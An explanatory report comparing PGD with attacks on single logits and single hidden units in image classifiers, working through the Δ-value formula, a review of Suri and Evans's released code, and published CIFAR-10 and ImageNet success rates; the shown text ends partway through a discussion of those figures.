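# Adversarial attacks on single logits and single hidden units compared with full gradient attacks

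## What is a single-target attack, and how does it differ from PGD?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model's answer wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers. An attacker might change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person still sees a car, but the classifier's label switches from "car" to "dog". In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Serban, Poll and Visser date the practice to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. The term "adversarial example" appeared about ten years later, after Szegedy and colleagues found that surprisingly small changes make deep neural networks fail.

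The standard way to build such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's output is from the right answer. This loss depends on all the classifier's output scores. A single-target attack focuses on only one output score, one rival class or one unit inside the network. It is often weaker because it uses less information, but on some models it succeeds where PGD fails.

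### From pixels to a label

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a neural classifier as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the input x to the first layer holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 1.

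The numbers that the network computes along the way are its hidden units. In a convolutional layer, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, each filter produces a map of values, and researchers usually count the whole map (one "channel") as a single unit. The hidden units that feed directly into the output layer are the last-layer features, h. A final matrix W and a list of constants b turn them into one raw score per class, the logits:

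z = Wh + b

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, so the logits alone determine the label. Adding 5 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the label, because both depend only on the differences between logits.

### The budget, and what the attacker knows

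The perturbation δ is the attacked input minus the original one, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size that δ may have, as measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, a common setting on CIFAR-10, all pixel values may change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

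The two norms permit different attacks. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020), which introduced the attack on a single hidden unit, tests CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget would let an attacker change one value by half its full range, which the L∞ budget forbids. A success rate therefore means little without its norm and ε. Neither norm perfectly measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

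White-box access means the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and so can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as conservative but realistic, because an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the original network. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, also assumes full white-box access.

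Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. "Single-target" refers to the one logit or hidden unit that the attack aims at to cause the error, not to a chosen label. Most of the single-target attacks below are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success.

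### PGD, step by step

The attacker's goal is a wrong label, but a label gives no slope to climb. It stays the same under almost every tiny change to a pixel and then jumps. Attackers therefore climb a smoother function in its place. With y for the true class, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, write the two usual choices in terms of logits:

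cross-entropy = −z_y + log Σ_c e^(z_c)

margin loss = −z_y + max_{c≠y} z_c

Cross-entropy equals −log p_y, so it grows as the true class's probability p_y falls. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Both are full losses, meaning that computing them requires all the logits.

One run of PGD under an L∞ budget goes like this:

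1. Start at the original input or, more often, at a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss and backward to get its gradient, which holds one slope for every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, keep the image valid, and return to step 2.

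Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the loop in one line, where Π stands for the return to the permitted set:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign ∇L(x(t)) ]

PGD increases the loss by gradient descent on the loss's negative, hence the "descent" in its name. A typical step is about a tenth of ε, so ten steps in the same direction move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. Gowal and colleagues found this popular default (sign steps, cross-entropy, fixed step size) suboptimal on every model and dataset they had tried over a year. This is a reason to check how well an author tuned PGD before believing that another attack beats it.

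The result of a PGD run depends on its starting point, so attackers use restarts, which are new runs from other random points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, and proposed PGD as a "universal" adversary among such attacks.

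Their evidence concerns how high the loss gets, and a high loss is only a proxy for a wrong label. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case where cross-entropy ranks two candidate perturbations in the wrong order. In a ten-class version, candidate A might give the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The predicted label is still right, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.11, or about 2.21. Candidate B gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51, so the label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks A and misses the adversarial example. The margin loss ranks them correctly, at about −0.10 for A and +0.04 for B.

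The choice of loss also affects how strong PGD is in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD on 43 defended models. Under the best-performing version of PGD, the models classified an average of 54.84% of inputs correctly when the attack used cross-entropy and 50.42% when it used the margin loss. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) also uses the margin loss for its attacks, describing it as stronger because it focuses on the two most likely classes. Gowal and colleagues saw little difference between the losses on most models, so a minority of models with poor cross-entropy gradients may account for much of the average gap.

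PGD is still routinely used. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) follows 20-step PGD runs on three models, one trained normally and two trained adversarially (on attacked images). In all three, the cross-entropy rises and then levels off. The two adversarially trained models finish with mean losses only 0.052 apart, and the paper concludes that mean loss does not reliably separate more robust models from less robust ones. The gap between loss and label therefore also affects how robustness is measured.

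Researchers mostly use AutoAttack for formal evaluations. It is Croce and Hein's bundle of four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that set their own step size. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Each adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses AutoAttack's components but cuts the default 100 steps to 40. One of the PGD versions targets nine rival classes one at a time, so AutoAttack already includes a single-target attack.

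### Scoring an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The attack success rate is the share of inputs whose prediction the attack changes. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that the two add up to 100% for a model that makes no mistakes on clean inputs. They may not add up to 100% for other models. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right, and an attack flips 40 of those and none of the other 20. Robust accuracy is then 40%. The success rate is also 40%, or 50% if the evaluator counts only the images that the model originally got right.

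Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy against every permitted perturbation, including those nobody has found. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, and Djilani and colleagues point out that for the usual norms the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 45.21% under PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts. Gowal and colleagues lowered this bound to 44.51% for the same model with a tuned PGD of 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, which took 900 times as many steps in total.

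### One logit, one logit difference, one hidden unit

A single-target attack usually keeps PGD's steps, projection and restarts, but maximizes a different function. Papers that compare "PGD" with a single-target attack are generally comparing PGD on a full loss with much the same loop on a narrower loss.

The narrowest objective at the output is a single logit. The attacker either raises the logit of a wrong class or lowers the logit of the true class, and ignores the other logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tests both. Progress on either objective doesn't guarantee that the predicted label will change. If the wrong class's logit rises from 1 to 3 while the true class's logit rises from 2 to 4, the attack has raised its target logit, but the classifier is still right.

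Maximizing a logit difference, z_t − z_y, avoids this problem. This is the logit of one chosen rival class t minus that of the true class y. Once it is positive, the true class no longer has the highest logit, so the label is wrong even if a third class has the highest. (A targeted attack in Carlini and Wagner's sense is stricter, since t must have a higher logit than every other class.) Robey and colleagues prove that a perturbation within the budget can fool the classifier if and only if one within the budget can make at least one of these differences positive. With K classes, the search for an adversarial example therefore splits into K − 1 independent searches, nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. The equivalence assumes that the attacker solves each search perfectly, which no gradient method can guarantee on a deep network. In a 2016 footnote, Carlini and Wagner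 similarly describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running one targeted attack per class and keeping the closest result.

Attacking the margin loss is similar to attacking a single logit difference, because at each step the loss equals the logit difference between the true class and its strongest rival. But the strongest rival may change between steps, whereas a logit-difference attack uses the same rival class for the whole run, even if that class currently ranks fifth.

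The objective of an attack on one hidden unit need not include any class. Suri and Evans pick a last-layer feature and push it by an amount that would flip the label if nothing else changed. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, pick one channel in a middle layer and push it as far as possible from its original value. For each channel, they train a separate generator network that turns an image into an attacked image in one pass, so the attack needs no PGD steps at run time. In either case, the attacker can move the unit and still fail to change the label, because every other unit can move too.

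Terms for hidden units are easy to misread. When Suri and Evans write of "neurons in the logits layer", they mean the inputs to that layer, not the logits themselves. Their VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, has ten logits on CIFAR-10 and 512 such inputs, so their ranking of "neurons" from 1 to 512 is a ranking of last-layer features. They also write z(x) for the features and l(x) for the logits, while most of the literature uses z for logits. Nakka and Alahi use "neuron" to mean a channel, as they explain in a footnote. The layer they chose in VGG16, a related network, also has 512 channels, but these are unrelated to Suri and Evans's 512 features.

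### Two meanings of "top-k"

The phrase "top-k" can also mislead. In papers on single-target attacks, k usually counts attempts. Suri and Evans attack the k most sensitive features separately and record a success if any one attempt works. They call this "k-NS", though "k-unit attack" is plainer. Gowal and colleagues save time by attacking only the T wrong classes with the highest logits. Nakka and Alahi submit up to 40 attacked versions of an image, one per chosen channel, and also need only one to work. Each attempt can use the whole perturbation budget, so in principle a larger k can only help the attacker.

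In other papers, k is the number of places in the model's ranking of classes that the attack targets. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) set the goal of making a model's k highest predictions match k chosen labels in a chosen order, excluding the true label. *QuadAttack* (2023) explains why order matters with the example of an attacker who wants to delay treatment for a patient rated "Very High Risk". The attacker would want the model's top three predictions to form a sensible gradation, because a jumble such as low, very high, minimal might raise suspicion. One perturbation has to meet all k requirements, and the task gets harder as k grows. This report uses the name "top-k prediction attack" only for this goal.

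### How the full gradient is built from single ones

The direction that PGD follows is a weighted sum of the directions that single-logit attacks follow, and the weights come out of a short calculation. Take cross-entropy, −z_y + log Σ_c e^(z_c), and let one logit z_c rise slightly. The second term rises at the rate e^(z_c) / Σ_j e^(z_j), which is just p_c. The first term contributes −1 if c is the true class and nothing otherwise. Applying the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the input, which Croce and Hein state in an equivalent form:

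∇CE = Σ_c (p_c − [c = y]) ∇z_c

where [c = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

Take three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the first of them true. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, with a sum of 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Subtracting 1 from the first gives weights of −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. PGD on cross-entropy pushes the true logit down and both rivals up, the stronger rival almost three times as hard as the weaker. Other objectives put different weights on the same three gradients:

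| What the attacker climbs | Weight on class 1 (true) | Weight on class 2 | Weight on class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Margin loss | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit difference, class 3 minus class 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit of class 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True logit alone, pushed down | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The margin loss keeps two terms of the sum and drops the rest. In the first three rows, the weights add up to zero, so raising all logits by the same amount doesn't change the attacker's objective. This is desirable because such a shift never changes the label. The weights in the last two rows don't add up to zero, so an attack on the logit of class 2 alone can use part of its budget to raise every logit at once.

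Because the cross-entropy weights cancel out in this way, one can regroup them by rival, as Yu and colleagues do for inputs that the model still classifies correctly:

∇CE = Σ_{c≠y} p_c ∇(z_c − z_y)

The cross-entropy gradient thus combines the gradients of all the logit differences, each weighted by the competing class's current probability. A class with a probability of one in a thousand gets almost no weight, even if it is the only class the attacker could reach within the perturbation budget.

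The weights also depend on the model's confidence. Multiplying the logits by ten, to (20, 10, 0), leaves the label unchanged but shrinks the weights to about −0.000045, 0.000045 and 0.000000002. These weights are in almost exactly the same proportions as those of the margin loss, and are small enough that rounding errors can matter. The weights in the other rows of the table do not change.

The same expansion goes one layer further back. Since z = Wh + b, each logit's gradient is itself a weighted sum of feature gradients, ∇z_c = Σ_i W_ci ∇h_i, where W_ci is the weight from feature i to class c. Substituting this gives

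∇CE = Σ_i [ Σ_c (p_c − [c = y]) W_ci ] ∇h_i

The bracketed term is the net weight that PGD puts on feature i. In the example with logits (2, 1, 0), suppose feature 1 feeds the three classes with weights 1, 0.5 and −1, and feature 2 feeds them with weights 0.5, 1 and −0.5. Cross-entropy gives the features net weights of −0.302 and 0.032, respectively. The margin loss gives them net weights of −0.5 and 0.5, which are equal in size.

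Feature 2 contributes little to the cross-entropy gradient because its effects on classes 2 and 3 mostly cancel. Increasing it raises class 2 relative to the true class (+0.122) but lowers class 3 (−0.090), which leaves only +0.032. For feature 1, both contributions are negative, so they add up. A single-unit attack on feature 2 follows ∇h_2 alone, so this cancellation doesn't affect it.

Opposing terms can also cancel at individual pixels, even with the margin loss. Ma and colleagues split the gradient of this loss into the gradient of the highest wrong logit and the negated gradient of the true logit. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the wrong logit at a rate of 3 and the true logit at a rate of 4. The sum is 3 − 4 = −1. PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the sign, so it darkens the pixel by a full step, while an attack on the wrong logit alone brightens it. For one tiny step, darkening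 is correct because it narrows the gap between the logits. But the slopes change as the attack proceeds, and Ma and colleagues found that attacking the single logit fooled the classifier more often on some defended models.

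## How does an attack on one hidden unit work?

To attack through one hidden unit, an attacker has to choose the unit and decide how much to change its output. Suri and Evans base both choices on the Δ-value, the smallest change to a unit's output that would flip the prediction if every other unit in its layer stayed the same. Units with low Δ-values are sensitive, since a small change is enough to cause an error. The definition doesn't refer to pixels or a perturbation budget. The attacker first works out what change inside the network would cause an error, then looks for an image that produces it.

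### The Δ-value and its formula

The Δ-value for last-layer features takes a few lines of algebra, because only a linear map separates these features from the logits. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) calls the full list of an image's last-layer features its "representation".

Let feature h_i change by δ while all other features stay fixed. The logit of each class c then changes in proportion to its weight on that feature, from z_c to z_c + W_ci δ. Rival c draws level with the true class y when

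z_c + W_ci δ = z_y + W_yi δ

and solving for δ gives

δ_c = (z_y − z_c) / (W_ci − W_yi)

The numerator is the rival's deficit, and the denominator is how much that deficit shrinks per unit of change in the feature. Each rival has its own δ_c, and the Δ-value is the one closest to zero. A change of exactly Δ produces a tie, and any change beyond it flips the label.

Suri and Evans print this fraction for one rival, ŷ, without specifying which rival they mean. Their definition of Δ as a minimum implies that it must be the rival with the smallest |δ_c|, which need not be the runner-up. Suppose the true class has a logit of 6, rival A has 4 and rival B has 2, and the unit feeds them with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2. A has a margin of 2 to make up and a weight gap of 0.4, so δ_A = 2/0.4 = 5. B has a margin of 4 but a weight gap of 1.0, so δ_B = 4/1.0 = 4. The Δ-value is therefore 4, and the lower-scoring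 rival sets it:

| Change in the unit | True class | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

PGD on the margin loss would start by pushing A against the true class, since A has the highest wrong logit.

The calculation takes little compute. A CIFAR-10 network with 512 last-layer features and nine rival classes needs 4,608 divisions per image, and one forward pass gives all the logits.

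### From the Δ-value to an attacked image

The attacker can't set a feature directly and has to find pixels that move it. The attack on one image goes like this:

1. Compute the Δ-value of every last-layer feature and pick a sensitive unit i.
2. Copy the image's own features and add Δ to entry i. This list of numbers, t, is the target representation.
3. Run PGD from the original image to find an input within the budget that comes as close as possible to producing t.
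4. Check whether the predicted label has changed. If it hasn't, try the next unit.

The attempts don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel.

The third step comes from earlier work. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that alters a source image, within an L∞ bound, until its hidden-layer activations resemble those of a target image from another class. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack that needs no target image. It reduces the Euclidean distance between an input's internal features and any list of numbers the attacker chooses. Suri and Evans add the choice of target, which is the image's own representation with one entry edited. There may be no image with exactly that representation, either within the budget or at all, so the attack can only try to get close to it.

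### The paper and the code

The paper gives the attack's objective in one line. The attacker looks for an input x′ that minimises

‖D(x′) − D̃(x)‖₂

where D is the classifier and D̃ is the same classifier with Δ added to unit i. Suri and Evans also use D for the predicted label when they define Δ, but here it has to mean a list of scores, since a distance between labels would give PGD nothing to follow.

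Read literally, this is an attack on the logits. The unit determines the ten target logits, and any input that produces them reaches the minimum. Many different combinations of 512 features give the same ten logits, so x′ could reach the minimum without changing unit i.

The code, which Suri (2020) released on GitHub under the name "sauron", measures the distance one layer earlier, at the features. With h′ for the features of x′, its loss is

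‖h′ − t‖₂ / ‖t‖₂ + 10 · |h′_i − t_i| / |t_i|

The first term is the relative distance from the whole target representation. Suri built the attack on the robustness library, whose tutorial *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* uses the same expression to reconstruct an image from its features, starting from noise. The second term is new and is ten times the relative error on the chosen unit. Suri and Evans describe the search as a Lagrangian formulation, in which a multiplier balances two goals. In the code, the multiplier is fixed at 10.

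To continue the example, suppose the unit's value on the clean image is 1.5, so its target is 5.5, and the target representation has a length of 20. At the start, the first term is 4/20 = 0.2 and the second is 10 × 4/5.5, or about 7.3, so nearly all of the loss comes from the chosen unit.

The released code defaults to an L2 budget of 0.5, 50 steps of length 0.025, 16 units per image and no restarts. The paper's PGD baseline used 100 steps and 20 restarts, but these defaults may not be the settings used for the published results.

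#### Features that can't go below zero

The closed-form formula allows a unit to move in either direction. If the example also has a rival C, with a logit of 3 and a weight of −0.8, then C's margin is 3 and its weight gap is −1.0. This gives δ_C = −3, which is closer to zero than B's 4. By this formula, the smallest change that flips the label is to lower the unit by 3, from 1.5 to −1.5. But the unit can't go below zero, because it is the output of a ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero.

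Suri's code is written for non-negative features. It filters the candidate changes on that assumption, then takes the smallest remaining one in absolute value. The filter removes C, so the Δ-value stays at 4.

Some units have no candidate left, because no rival has a larger weight on the unit than the true class has, and lowering the unit to zero isn't enough to cause an error. The code gives these units an infinite Δ-value and ranks them last. If the attack reaches them, the code substitutes the largest finite Δ-value in the batch. This is a poor target for causing an error, because raising such a unit can only help the true class. Any flip has to come from other features.

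ReLUs cause a second difficulty, because a unit that a ReLU has set to zero passes back no gradient for PGD to use in finding which pixels would activate it. The robustness library's *robustness.attacker module* offers a "fake ReLU" that behaves normally in the forward pass but lets the gradient through in the backward pass. Suri's code uses it for every architecture except VGG-19, the network used for the paper's CIFAR-10 results. On that network, an attack on an inactive unit may have no gradient to follow at the start.

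#### Ranking by scaled Δ

According to the paper, the attack tries units in order of their Δ-values. The code first rescales each value:

(Δ_i − mean of feature i) / standard deviation of feature i

The mean and standard deviation are computed from the feature's values across the dataset. Dividing by the standard deviation makes sense, because a change of 4 is large for a feature that hardly varies and small for one that often changes by 10. Subtracting the mean is harder to justify, since Δ is a change in the feature's value and the mean is an average of the values themselves.

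The two orders can differ. A unit with a Δ-value of 4, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 6, while a unit with a Δ-value of 6, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 2. The first unit is ahead when ranked by raw Δ-value, but the code ranks the second unit ahead of it.

The published results probably follow the code. Suri and Evans report that the units ranked after about 400th, out of 512, have almost no variance across the dataset. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation would rank exactly those units last, whereas there is no particular reason that raw Δ-values would do so.

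#### Choosing the best step by cross-entropy

A run of 50 steps produces 50 candidate images, and the attack has to return one of them. The robustness library can keep the candidate with the best loss. Suri wrote a similar rule for keeping the candidate that pushes the chosen unit furthest past its target, but another function in the code overrides this rule with cross-entropy, which is a full loss. By default, the attack therefore returns the candidate with the highest cross-entropy against the model's original prediction.

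The paper doesn't mention this choice. A command-line option is meant to turn it off, but typing "False" after it leaves it on, because Python treats any non-empty text as true here.

How the attack chooses which candidate to keep could matter quite a lot. The distance loss penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short, and the target is only a tie between classes. A run might cross into another class at step 20 and drift back by step 50. If the attack kept the candidate closest to the target representation, it could miss the error. Choosing the candidate with the highest cross-entropy will usually catch it, though the example from Robey and colleagues shows that the image with the highest cross-entropy isn't always misclassified.

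#### What counts as a success

Suri and Evans define the attack success rate as one minus accuracy, which includes images that the model misclassified before the attack. The code instead counts only images whose predicted label changes, even if the new label is correct.

The published numbers don't fit the paper's rule, at least not over the whole test set. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 21.7% of clean images, but the paper lists a 12.5% success rate for the one-unit L2 attack on it. The 12.5% could follow the code's rule, or it could cover only images that the model originally classified correctly.

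### How far is the attack truly "single-unit"?

How closely the attack targets a single hidden unit depends on which part of the attack one considers. The search direction comes very close to targeting only unit i. On the clean image, every feature except unit i already matches the target, so both terms of the loss act only on unit i, and the first step of PGD follows only ∇h_i.

After that step other features have moved too, and the first term starts to pull them back, but only weakly. The first term's gradient with respect to the features always has length 1/‖t‖, while the second term's has length 10/|t_i|. Since |t_i| can't exceed ‖t‖, the push on the chosen unit is at least ten times as strong as the first term's entire pull. In the example, the lengths are 0.05 and about 1.8, a ratio of 36. These figures apply before the chain rule carries the gradients back to the pixels, where a feature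 that reacts strongly to small pixel changes can still have a disproportionate effect.

The first term also makes the attack more single-unit in one respect, because the code penalises changes to the other 511 features, even where those changes would help to cause an error. PGD on h_i alone would not restrict those changes.

The rest of the procedure uses the whole output, computing Δ from all the logits and their weights and selecting the returned image by cross-entropy. Suri and Evans don't report a comparison with that selection switched off, which would be needed to tell how much targeting a single unit achieves by itself. Their results therefore measure a search guided by one unit, probably with a full-loss check on the candidates it produces.

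### Reaching Δ and flipping the label

An attack can change the label without moving the unit by Δ, and it can move the unit by Δ without changing the label. Both follow from writing out how far rival c ends up ahead of the true class on the attacked image:

z′_c − z′_y = (z_c − z_y) + Σ_j (W_cj − W_yj)(h′_j − h_j)

The sum runs over all the features, and the chosen unit supplies only one term. The Δ-value is the answer when all the other terms are zero.

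Rival B trails by 4 and gains 1.0 for each increase of 1.0 in the hidden unit. If the budget lets the attacker raise the unit by only 2.5, B still trails by 1.5. The label flips if the other 511 features together contribute 1.6 in B's favour, or about 0.003 each, although the unit stopped well short of Δ. If the attacker instead raises the unit by 4.2, more than Δ, but the other features shift 0.5 against B, B gains only 3.7 and stays behind. Unless another rival takes the lead, the attack fails despite moving the unit past its target.

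Changing one feature without changing the others is difficult because they all depend on the same pixels and share most of the network's earlier layers. A perturbation that raises a feature associated with tyres probably also raises other features associated with vehicles. These side effects help the attacker when they push the classification towards the same rival class.

Suri and Evans thought that hardly any input could reach the Δ-values of features with almost no variance, but attacks that used those values as objectives still caused misclassifications. In these cases, the direction of the Δ-value seems to matter more than its size. Suri's code has an option that reports separately how often the label flipped and how often the unit reached its target, but the paper gives only the first figure. The check for reaching the target also assumes that the unit has to rise, so a unit that had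 to fall would pass it before the attack began.

One can test directly whether changing a single unit is enough to cause an error. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, computed a layer's channels for a clean image and for its attacked version. They then replaced selected clean channels with the attacked ones, left the others unchanged and ran the rest of the network. The definition of Δ also holds everything else fixed, but here the size of the change comes from a real attack on the pixels.

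The experiment replaced channels in the 16-channel first layer of an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The attack was Auto-PGD, the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack, and on its own it reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing one channel lowered accuracy by at most 19%. Replacing certain sets of three channels lowered it by more than 90%, while most other sets of three had little effect. Two other attacks did comparable damage only when almost all the channels were replaced.

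So even when PGD breaks a model completely, the change it makes to any one of these channels is usually harmless by itself. This doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do by concentrating on a single unit, because Auto-PGD optimizes a full loss instead of targeting one unit. The first layer is also far from the last-layer features that Suri and Evans attack. But the result fits the arithmetic above, in which an error normally needs contributions from several units.

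### Why the formula stops at the last layer

The closed form works because each logit is a linear function of each last-layer feature. A unit further back affects the logits through more ReLUs, so the relationship changes slope wherever one of them switches on or off.

Suppose a hidden unit in a middle layer feeds two later units, and the rival class trails the true class by 2. One later unit is active, and through it the rival gains 0.1 on the true class for each change of 1 in the hidden unit. The other is inactive until the change exceeds 3, and then it adds 2 to that rate. The rival has gained 0.3 by the time the change reaches 3, and it makes up the remaining 1.7 at a rate of 2.1, so the label flips at about 3.8. The formula divides the margin by the slope at the starting point, which gives 2/0.1 = 20. If a later unit that helps the rival switches off instead, the flip may come much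 later than the formula predicts, or never.

An exact answer is still possible, but it takes a search. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm for networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and similar piecewise-linear parts. It divides a line segment in the network's input space into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. One could treat the layers after a chosen unit as a separate network, vary that unit along a line while holding the other units in its layer fixed, and apply the Δ formula to each piece.

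ExactLine often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows as d^l for l ReLU layers of d units each. An attacker would also have to repeat the search for every unit and every image, whereas the last layer needs only one division for each rival class.

In convolutional layers, "changing a channel" is ambiguous because a channel's map of values can be changed in many ways. Spreading a change evenly over the map would generally give different Δ-values from making the whole change at one position.

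The same obstacle arises for changes to a network's weights. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a chosen output. The formula requires the later layers to be locally invertible, so that one can work back from the desired logits to the values the altered layer must produce. ReLU and pooling layers don't generally allow this. In networks that contain them, the method can still find a change that works, but the size of that change is only an upper bound on the minimum. Changing several layers at once has no closed-form solution.

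Suri and Evans attack only the last layer and leave the other layers to future work. Nakka and Alahi attack channels in the middle layers, using a method that needs no target value.

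## How often do single-unit attacks succeed compared with PGD?

On standard models, attacking sixteen last-layer features one at a time can fool the classifier about as often as PGD does. A single feature is usually enough on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. These results come from one table in Suri and Evans's paper, which also includes a defended model that the sixteen-feature attack fools more often than PGD does.

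### The experiment

Suri and Evans used VGG-19 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each dataset, they attacked one model with standard training and others with adversarial training. Judging by file names in Suri's code, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models had training budgets of 0.5 (L2) and 8/255 (L∞), and the ImageNet ones had 3 (L2) and 4/255 (L∞). Another CIFAR-10 model was trained with a penalty on sensitive units instead of adversarial training.

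The table gives results under both norms. PGD used 100 steps and 20 restarts. The k-unit attack targeted the k most sensitive units for each image, with k set to 1, 4, 8 or 16. PGD therefore had 20 attempts per image and the largest unit attack had 16, though an attempt may not have taken the same amount of computation in both.

These are the main CIFAR-10 comparisons:

| Model | Norm | Units tried | Success of unit attack | Success of PGD |
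|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L2 | 1 | 33.0% | 97.8% |
| Standard | L2 | 16 | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Sensitivity-trained | L2 | 16 | 45.5% | 40.8% |
| Sensitivity-trained | L∞ | 16 | 66.9% | 49.5% |

### Is one unit "nearly as effective"?

The paper's abstract describes attacks on one sensitive neuron as finding adversarial examples "nearly as effectively" as attacks on the full model, which is true of the standard ImageNet model, where attacking one unit changes 96.1% of predictions under L2. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, single-unit attacks succeed about a third as often as PGD. They also succeed less often than PGD on the adversarially trained models, with an L2 success rate of only 12.5% on one of the CIFAR-10 models.

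The abstract is easier to defend if "single" describes each attempt rather than the whole attack. Each attempt targets one unit, and sixteen attempts together come within 0.1 percentage points of PGD's success rate on the standard CIFAR-10 model. But the combined rate can be high even if each attempt usually fails. If the sixteen attempts were independent, each would need to succeed on only 21% of images to give a combined rate of 97.7%. This is only a rough guide, because some images are harder to attack than others and so the attempts aren't independent.

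Attacking one unit probably works so much better on ImageNet partly because the budget is large enough for an inefficient attack to succeed. MadryLab publishes PGD results for the models in its *robustness package*, the library on which Suri built the attack. Its standard ImageNet ResNet-50 classifies 76.13% of clean images correctly, but only 2.98% under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 0.12% with a budget of 3. If Suri and Evans used a budget of 3, as their PGD figures suggest, their attack had six times the budget PGD needs to make the model misclassify nearly every image.

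On CIFAR-10, the budget exceeds what PGD needs by a smaller factor, probably about two. The library's standard CIFAR-10 model, also a ResNet-50, keeps 7.34% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 0.14% at 0.5, the budget that Suri and Evans used. The figures for VGG-19 may differ somewhat. The number of classes may matter too, because changing one unit could raise the logits of 999 wrong classes on ImageNet but only nine on CIFAR-10. Repeating the one-unit attack on ImageNet with a budget of 0.5 would show how much of the 96.1% depends on the larger budget.

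### Problems with the published figures

In the first version of Suri and Evans's paper, the PGD success rates for the two adversarially trained ImageNet models were 64.9% and 66.4%. Both match the accuracies that MadryLab published for its own models, subtracted from 100:

| ImageNet model and attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | 100% minus accuracy under PGD | Correct predictions that PGD changed |
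|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-trained, L2 budget 3 | 57.90% | 35.09% | 64.9% | 39.4% |
| L∞-trained, L∞ budget 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.58% | 66.4% | 46.2% |

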